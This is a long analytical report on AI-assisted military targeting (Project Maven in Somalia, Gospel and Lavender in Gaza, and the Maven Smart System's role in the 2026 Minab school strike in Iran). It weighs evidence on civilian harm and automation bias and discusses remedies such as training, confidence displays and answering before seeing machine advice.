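Shabibi wrote his analysis for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action, and The Intercept co-published it in November 2026. According to Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, except for the deaths per strike and the last column,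 which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because it is based on a comparison of about nine strikes with just over 30.

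Maven may have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets more quickly. If so, AI would have added to civilian deaths even if analysts had checked every output properly.

The main difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) describes as a relaxation of targeting standards. Previously, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

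A drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. This is one anonymous account, but weak vetting could have caused more civilian deaths with or without AI.

The rule change came nine months before Maven, so Shabibi's first period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. A better comparison would start in April 2017 and include a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not used. Researchers would also need to know which strikes used Maven, and that remains classified.

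The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the second period may combine two organisations' methods. On the same page, Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions killed at least 91 civilians in almost 19 years. Shabibi's comparison has at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, presumably because it includes strikes that are harder to attribute to US forces. If such strikes were more common in the second period, including them would exaggerate the increase.

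Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion from these figures, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase either. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish.

Bot Mutiny found no response from the Pentagon in the article. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures for Somalia. The military's count of civilian deaths is far lower than Airwars'. By July 2019, US Africa Command had acknowledged two, according to The Intercept.

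Official findings may reveal little about over-reliance, as a Pentagon inquiry into an April 2018 strike in Somalia shows. The strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The inquiry accepted that a woman and child had died but found that personnel had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). If so, the procedures failed to protect them. Nobody has established whether Maven played any part.

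Early versions of Maven also made many mistakes. Manson reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny points out that these figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there. Analysts who saw that many errors would have had good reason to distrust the software. The greater danger may have been an omission error, such as assuming that a courtyard was empty because the software had not marked anyone in it.

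### How Gospel and Lavender work

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to help it choose targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other facilities to attack, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants.

The Israeli military says that its AI system Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The system draws on surveillance and other intelligence, and analysts decide whether to accept its suggestions. A 2023 report by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, summarised by The Conversation, said that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in the first ten weeks of the war,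 but OPB does not say how many Gospel proposed, so the number of strikes is poor evidence of how much officers relied on it.

Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to choose targets. In their account, the process worked as follows:

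1. Developers trained the software on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data about people in Gaza. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army chose a cut-off score. People above it became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.
4. An officer briefly checked a name and approved it.
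5. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when the person returned home.
6. Officers chose a bomb, compared the expected civilian deaths with the number permitted and authorised the attack.

Lowering the cut-off score produces more targets with no extra work, but the added people resemble known militants less closely, so they are more likely to be civilians. The officer who approves a name has no influence over the cut-off.

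Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Faulty data also makes human checks less effective. If the software links a phone to the wrong person, an officer who checks the same phone records will probably repeat the mistake.

### What the officers reported

Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source says that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

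According to Abraham, the army checked a sample of Lavender's choices by hand and found that about 10 per cent were wrong. If the rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But the rate depends on where the army set the cut-off and on whom it counted as a militant, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Checking a target's sex would catch few of these mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and 20 of those 100 are women. If officers removed those 20, 80 of the remaining 980 names would still be wrong, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to 8.2 per cent.

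A longer review was probably feasible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working 12-hour shifts could complete the longer review in 26 days. An army that waits for someone to come home can usually decide beforehand how long to spend on the check, whereas a Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming has a minute to decide. However, ten minutes would help only if officers had independent evidence to look at.

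Abraham's sources also said that the army considered it acceptable to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, and many more in an attack on a senior commander. These limits applied even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

### The military's denials and later accounts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" (Washington Times, 2024). The IDF said that its analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and its own restrictions. In a response to the Guardian, it added that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality, which prohibit attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

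In the same response, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Much of Abraham's account is compatible with a database that combines intelligence about individuals. However, he also describes a score for how likely someone is to be a militant, and the IDF denies making such predictions. The IDF describes an order to verify every target, while Abraham's sources describe permission to skip most of the verification. Both descriptions could be accurate if commanders made exceptions to a general order that remained in force.

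In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a further Washington Post investigation from later in 2024 and conclude that the initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They believe that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. But they do not explain what in the Post's reporting contradicts the 20-second claim. Commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and also left officers little to do, so the accounts may conflict less than Kahn and colleagues suggest.

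| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The military uses digital tools to produce many targets. | Its own statements | Documented |
| Lavender combines intelligence about individuals. | The military's statement and unnamed officers | Documented |
| Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. | Unnamed officers | Disputed: the military denies making such predictions |
| Officers could adopt the list without examining the intelligence. | Unnamed officers | Disputed: the military says that analysts must verify each target |
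| Checks took about 20 seconds. | An unnamed officer | Disputed: Kahn and colleagues consider it likely to be wrong |
| About 10 per cent of the people on the list were not militants. | Unnamed officers | Unconfirmed |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for a junior militant. | Unnamed officers | Unconfirmed: the military says that it follows the rules on proportionality |

Accounts from six officers with direct experience are better evidence than a single leak, but the officers may have worked in the same units or during the same weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the IDF's systems, but judges that the evidence suggests a greater interest in speed than in accuracy.

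### Bias, orders and tolerated harm

When an officer approves a target's name after a few seconds and civilians die, outside observers cannot tell whether the officer trusted the software too much, commanders had told officers to accept its output, or commanders had decided that the deaths were acceptable.

| | Operator bias | Order to accept | Tolerated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | An operator has the time, evidence and authority to check, but defers to the software. | Commanders tell operators to accept the output, or leave no time for anything else. | Commanders expect an attack to kill civilians and authorise it. |
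| **Evidence that would support it** | Operators under the same instructions approve names that contradict evidence on their screens. | Review times fall across a whole unit when a new instruction arrives. | Forecasts made before the attack match the deaths and are within the permitted limit. |
| **What would change the outcome** | Better training or displays | Different instructions and more time | A lower limit on civilian deaths |

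Abraham's account mostly describes orders and tolerated harm. Officers who were allowed to adopt a list without examining it were following policy, whether or not they trusted the software. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues do not classify the reported approvals as automation bias. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments also tended to reject machine recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This makes a widespread personal bias less likely, though people may behave differently in war than in an experiment. Some of Abraham's sources may also have trusted Lavender, since people can stop checking when nobody expects them to.

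A commander who orders officers to adopt a list, knowing that 10 per cent of it is wrong, is also deciding to tolerate attacks on some people who are not militants. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, an essay in +972 Magazine, similarly argues for keeping attention on human decisions.

The distinction matters because better checking may prevent only a small part of the harm. Suppose an army attacks 100 people on a list, ten of whom are not militants, and each attack also kills five bystanders. The attacks kill 510 civilians. If officers caught every wrong name, they would prevent ten attacks and 60 civilian deaths, about 12 per cent of the total. The other 450 civilians would die in attacks on people whom the software had identified correctly.

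In Somalia, the looser rules and the pilot's account of weak vetting are evidence that policy and practice changed. There is no comparable evidence about how analysts treated Maven's output, so operator bias is possible but untested.

Investigators could distinguish automation bias from the effects of orders or time pressure if they had operators' instructions, logs of what each operator saw and how long they spent on it, the names operators rejected, and the forecasts of civilian deaths. They could also test operators on a list of names with known mistakes, giving them enough time and evidence to find the mistakes. If operators caught most of them but had approved similar ones in the war, orders or lack of time probably constrained them. Missing them in both settings would be better evidence of bias, provided the test was no harder than their normal work.

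The US military may not even have a record of which strikes used AI. A US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. According to an investigation by Airwars and The Independent (Airwars, 2026), this appears to be the first time the US military has accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. But when the investigators asked about AI's role, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used it. Without that information, the military cannot find out whether anyone relied too much on the software.

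## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war against Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners chose and organised targets with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike in Somalia or Gaza, people involved in an official inquiry have named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. They spoke anonymously, however, and the Pentagon has not published the inquiry.

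### What the Maven Smart System does

Katrina Manson described Maven in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war". Users see a map covered in white dots, each with information such as coordinates, elevation and whether the object is friendly or hostile. Palantir makes the interface, and other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, supply AI that recognises objects. The software combines more than 150 data inputs, according to Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon inquiry, carried in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Working from a single picture is convenient, but it exposes every user to the same mistakes.

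The table shows where the software and the people enter the targeting cycle. It draws on Bloomberg's account, Military Times, and Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording known sites | Little, because the records sit in separate intelligence databases | Analysts classify each site and update its record |
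| Building a picture | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar and reports; Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents | Staff feed in potential targets |
| Choosing targets | Suggests targets and ranks them | Planners judge which ones serve the operation's aims |
| Planning the attack | Recommends weapons and works out needs such as fuel | Planners settle the details |
| Review | Drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times | Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers check the target |
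| Approval and launch | Does not make the decision | A commander decides, and a crew fires |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. Maven therefore works with a human in the loop, but most of the people involved see a target only after the software has organised and ranked the information about it. The legal review is also less independent than it appears if a lawyer starts from a justification that the same system drafted.

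Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Those figures matter most for moving or hidden targets, but they have little bearing on Minab, because the military already had the site on record.

### The efficiency claims

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff had selected and reviewed fixed targets beforehand, so nobody had to make decisions at that pace. Manson cautions that the total was "not exclusively down to AI". It also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles, and on a list of Iranian sites that Central Command had compiled over decades.

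Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that preparing about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, these figures mean that labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. Sankar also said that the technology makes American personnel "50 times more productive than the adversary", but he did not explain how he had measured the enemy's productivity.

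A person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. That may be enough to match a known site to a weapon, but not to investigate whether the site's record is still accurate. Sankar, whose company sells the software, also seems to leave out of his comparison the analysts who built the list and the reviewers who came later.

Officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a more modest account of the same change. They said staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they served an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. As with the Air Force's planning trials, these figures measure how fast the work went but not how many mistakes people caught.

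### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images suggest that the school had complete walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

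An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note did not reach commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a June report in the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

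In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Diplomatic talks had just collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. The Revolutionary Guard's naval arm was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification and became a recommended target for the first day.

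People then reviewed it in several stages, and confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. Former military officials told Albergotti that a fixed site of this kind is a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, or whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

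No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which might have questioned the classification, reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

The first airstrikes of the war began at 9.45 a.m., and by ten school staff were reportedly calling parents to collect their children. The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026) puts the strike on the school a little less than an hour later. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. Amnesty found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*.

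### The death toll

Estimates of the number killed range from 155 to more than 175. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy in an assessment updated on 8 October. O'Connor (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

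The higher figures mostly come from Iranian officials. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in the first days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In November, the Iranian broadcaster Press TV put the toll at 168, including 123 children aged seven to 12, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The totals differ by about 20, but most sources that count the children separately give 120 or slightly more.

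### Two explanations

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry described a series of failures that included reliance on AI.

| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who they were** | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials directly involved in the inquiry |
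| **Where the error began** | Analysts missed the changes to the site or did not record them in the targeting database | Nobody corrected the old classification, though an analyst had noted the changes |
| **Why it survived** | Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target | Little time, few civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on Maven |
| **Role of AI** | It did not cause the error and might have caught it | Some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence |

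The two explanations give the same origin for the error but different reasons why nobody caught it. The September account deserves more weight on the second point because its sources had worked on the inquiry, but it describes an unpublished document, and outsiders cannot question those sources.

Over-reliance is a human failure involving a machine, so it does not fit the choice between humans and AI in Albergotti's headline. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, makes a similar objection to the military's description of the strike as "human error". It argues that targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions, so the duty to verify a target should also cover the accuracy and reliability of the system.

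A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that the software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the data, although users' expectations often differ from the contract.

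Lawyers have focused on the failure to verify, regardless of who or what caused it. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argued in March that the school's civilian character was "visible, documented, and verifiable".

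Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the mission also found the school was "the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore hit what planners had aimed at, but this does not mean the planners knew it was a school. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also places the school in the same walled compound as the base, but reports that a fence had separated the two for over a decade.

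### Whether this was automation bias

Human analysts, not Maven, had labeled the site a "Revolutionary Guard facility" years earlier. Maven recommended a first-day strike on the site and apparently gave no warning that the site's record was out of date.

If staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to warn them, they made an omission error, but not the kind seen in Skitka's experiment, where students relied on an aid that usually did alert them to events. It is unclear why staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect stale intelligence, and Palantir says it was never meant to do this. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "misuse" for relying on a system to do more than it can. A user can make this mistake on the first day, before a long run of correct outputs has encouraged carelessness.

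Whether the staff should have known better depends on what evidence they could see.

| Evidence of the school | Where it was | Could a reviewer have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note of 2019 | In a tool with no link to the targeting database | Only by searching that tool |
| The satellite images used for targeting | In the reviewers' hands | Reportedly not, because the images were seven years old and did not show the school |
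| More recent satellite images | Available commercially | Yes, by asking for a comparison |
| The school's website, social media posts and business listing | On the public internet | Yes, with a simple search |

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the satellite images were seven years old in February 2026. This is puzzling because the images would then date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch had been visible from above for at least a year. Either the images were older or less detailed than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. In the second case, reviewers had contrary evidence in front of them, and the argument for automation bias is much stronger. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the date and resolution of the images.

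Even if those images were useless, the rest of the evidence was easy to find. Staff who relied on Maven instead of looking for themselves would therefore fit what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. No account describes the strong form, in which a reviewer would have recognised the school and approved the strike anyway.

The reviewers may instead have trusted the database, and might have trusted it just as much without Maven. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The earlier reviews of the Minab building had also failed to correct its entry. To show that Maven made reviewers less careful, investigators would need to compare how carefully the same staff checked sites that Maven recommended and sites that reached them in other ways. Over-reliance on AI is a plausible contributing cause, but there is stronger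 evidence that people had trusted a bad record for years.

In another incident, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. This is closer to the typical case of over-reliance, because the machine's own output was wrong. The analysts were misled even though the system had access to both intercepted signals and open sources.

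### Whether a slower process would have found the school

More time would have helped little if staff had spent it rereading the same record. In a hypothetical case, four reviewers each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem in the target file. Together they have about a 19 per cent chance if their chances are independent, and less if they tend to overlook the same things. One person who looks at a recent satellite image and searches for the site's name might have an 80 per cent chance.

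Suppose, for illustration, that this independent check takes ten minutes per target, so checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. Central Command's civilian-harm staff had ten people before the cuts and one afterwards. Working 12-hour shifts, the full team could have finished in about a day and a half, but the remaining member would have needed two weeks, too long for a timetable of a few days.

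The actual civilian-harm reviews may not have worked so well. They included mapping a target's civilian surroundings and assessing whether civilians would be present, but Bloomberg's account does not establish whether this would have raised questions about Minab. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who think the abolished policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their judgement is about many strikes and does not settle what would have happened in the Minab strike.

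The government also created the time pressure itself. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing during combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Central Command could have left a doubtful building off the first day's list, and staff could have checked a fixed site at any point in the previous decade. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected profession and said he had struggled to find people for it as early as 2017.

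### More strikes, more errors

A military can make its targeting more accurate and still hit more wrong targets if it also strikes many more targets overall. In the following invented example, new software halves the error rate and lets a force strike ten times as many targets in the same period.

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 4% | 2% |
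| Wrong targets struck | 4 | 20 |

If the number of strikes rises tenfold and the error rate halves, the number of errors rises fivefold, from four to 20. To keep it at four, the software would have to cut the error rate to a tenth of its old level, from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

The comparison assumes that the extra strikes would not otherwise have happened. If the force would eventually have struck the same 1,000 targets, the old process would have hit 40 wrong ones and the new process only 20. In that case the faster process saves lives, provided that it is also more accurate. The Iran campaign may have involved both additional strikes and faster strikes on targets that would have been hit anyway. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", which suggests that part of the gain came from working through an existing list faster.

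The error rate is also likely to rise as the number of targets grows. If a staff has 100 hours for checking, it can spend an hour on each of 100 targets but only six minutes on each of 1,000. And once a force has struck the sites it knows best, it will move on to sites it knows less well.

### Speed and success

In O'Connor's Newsweek article of 26 November, Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the Iran war had surprised them. In his view, the targeting systems mainly serve to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and do not assess whether striking more of them brings success. He also warned that operators have very little time to review each target, and that a design flaw can cause large problems when the software does so much of the work.

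The course of the war gives Feldstein's argument some support. American forces struck about 13,000 targets within a month, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz nearly nine months after the war began. Hitting many targets quickly was not enough to win, though this does not establish that slower targeting would have done better or that the software misled anyone about the prospects of victory. If leaders treated the number of strikes as a measure of success, they relied too much on a statistic, which is a different mistake from relying too much on the software's recommendations.

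Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties had often come "from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of AI-assisted operations, because without those checks a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

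Minab is a poor example of such an assessment. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings at the end of November.

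## Training, interface design and rules meant to preserve human judgement

After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that flags inconsistent intelligence. Better analyst training, a longer review or a stricter rule might also have prompted someone to recheck the school. Kahn and colleagues group such remedies by whether they target the user, the system's design or the organisation. They support their recommendations with case studies, and much of the experimental evidence comes from students, pilots and doctors.

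Remedies for over-reliance can make people check more of a machine's outputs or help them correct more of the errors in the outputs they check. Nearly all remedies take time, some before an operation and others during one, while a decision about a target is pending.

### Teaching people when to doubt

A general warning is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though she had warned them about the aid. No unwarned group used the aid for comparison, so the warning may have had some effect, but it did not specify which instructions to doubt.

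Teaching specific limits should work better, though this has not been tested. A battle manager who knows that a planning tool ignores cloud cover can check the forecast whenever the tool proposes an infrared weapon. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but that comparison could not show that their training was the reason.

Without such teaching, drivers of partly automated cars mostly learn what the car can do by using it, according to Kahn and colleagues. A software update may add functions with only written notes to explain them. Some drivers misuse or misunderstand the system after only a few trips. In at least one study, drivers who had first used a more capable system also trusted others that might be less capable. Kahn and colleagues therefore recommend qualification standards for users. An armed force could apply this by requalifying operators after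 each major update, which would take staff time but not delay an engagement.

Some experimental evidence supports training with deliberate system failures. People who saw a system's mistakes early tended to check it more or make fewer errors. But participants in Nourani's experiment also underestimated the system, so a course full of failures could teach soldiers to reject good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by teaching trainees how to recognise failures and telling them how often failures occur in the field.

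Operators may also forget the lesson, because errors are rare in ordinary work. For example, an operator who handles 50 outputs a shift, from software that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, will see an error about once in 200 shifts. Refresher exercises would therefore have to include errors.

Manual practice is meant to preserve the skill operators need to recognise a bad output and take over. The extra time it takes can be estimated from the Air Force's third planning trial, where people took about 19 minutes to write courses of action and the software took less than one. If the software takes a minute per plan, a staff that writes one plan in every 20 by hand spends about 38 minutes writing all 20, compared with 20 minutes using only the software. The extra 18 minutes would be a serious delay during a battle but a minor one in an exercise.

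Experienced operators may still fail to look for problems they know how to spot, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Showing confidence and giving reasons

Designers display a system's confidence in each output to direct users' attention to doubtful cases. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when users are not told how confident the system is in each case. If a system is usually right but less accurate in fog, an analyst can use the lower scores for foggy images to decide which outputs to check. The analyst then checks fewer outputs than before and may catch more errors.

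A confidence score helps only if it falls when the machine is likely to be wrong. DARPA's competence-reporting research addressed this problem. The score also covers only what the software checks. Software could give a 99 per cent confidence score for a match between a building and a database entry even if the entry is ten years old.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. In a 1992 experiment consistent with this finding, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75 per cent of the pilots using it followed the instruction, while 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. However, a screen that shows evidence without a recommendation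 leaves the user more work and so loses some of the speed gained from automation.

Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations, which are meant to expose faulty reasoning, did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. Earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues also suggested that explanations reinforce trust. One reason may be that people judge reasoning more favourably when they think it comes from a computer. In an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students judged advice with identical reasoning to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a person.

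Explanations did help in a different sense in *Black Box Warfare*, by making Israeli military personnel less averse to a targeting system's recommendations. The findings are compatible, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice also makes them more willing to accept bad advice, unless it helps them tell good advice from bad.

In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and explanations raise acceptance of both kinds.

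| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 83 |

The explanations reduce total errors. People reject good advice nine fewer times, but they accept bad advice (a commission error) two more times. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a strike in a city. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy, or only how often people agree with the system, would miss this.

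An explanation should be most useful when it refers to something the reader can verify. A crew can check the altitude of an aircraft labelled "hostile because it is descending", but a list of statistical weights gives them nothing to check.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A system can withhold its advice until the user has recorded a judgement. The user has to look at the evidence first, which should reduce weak automation bias. The recorded judgement also provides the unaided answer that Guo and colleagues need to measure reliance.

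People who answer before seeing a machine's advice can still defer to it. In experiments with Holbrook and colleagues' participants and Rosbach's pathologists, some adopted machine advice that made their answers worse. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice from the start, so neither measured how much deference answering first prevents.

Requiring people to give their own answer before seeing the machine's takes a lot of time, because they must assess every case without its help. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take one analyst 167 hours, or 20 analysts a little over eight hours each. That is feasible for a list of fixed sites but impossible for a missile warning. For routine cases, a unit could require a first answer on only a random sample.

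### Reflection machines and defeaters

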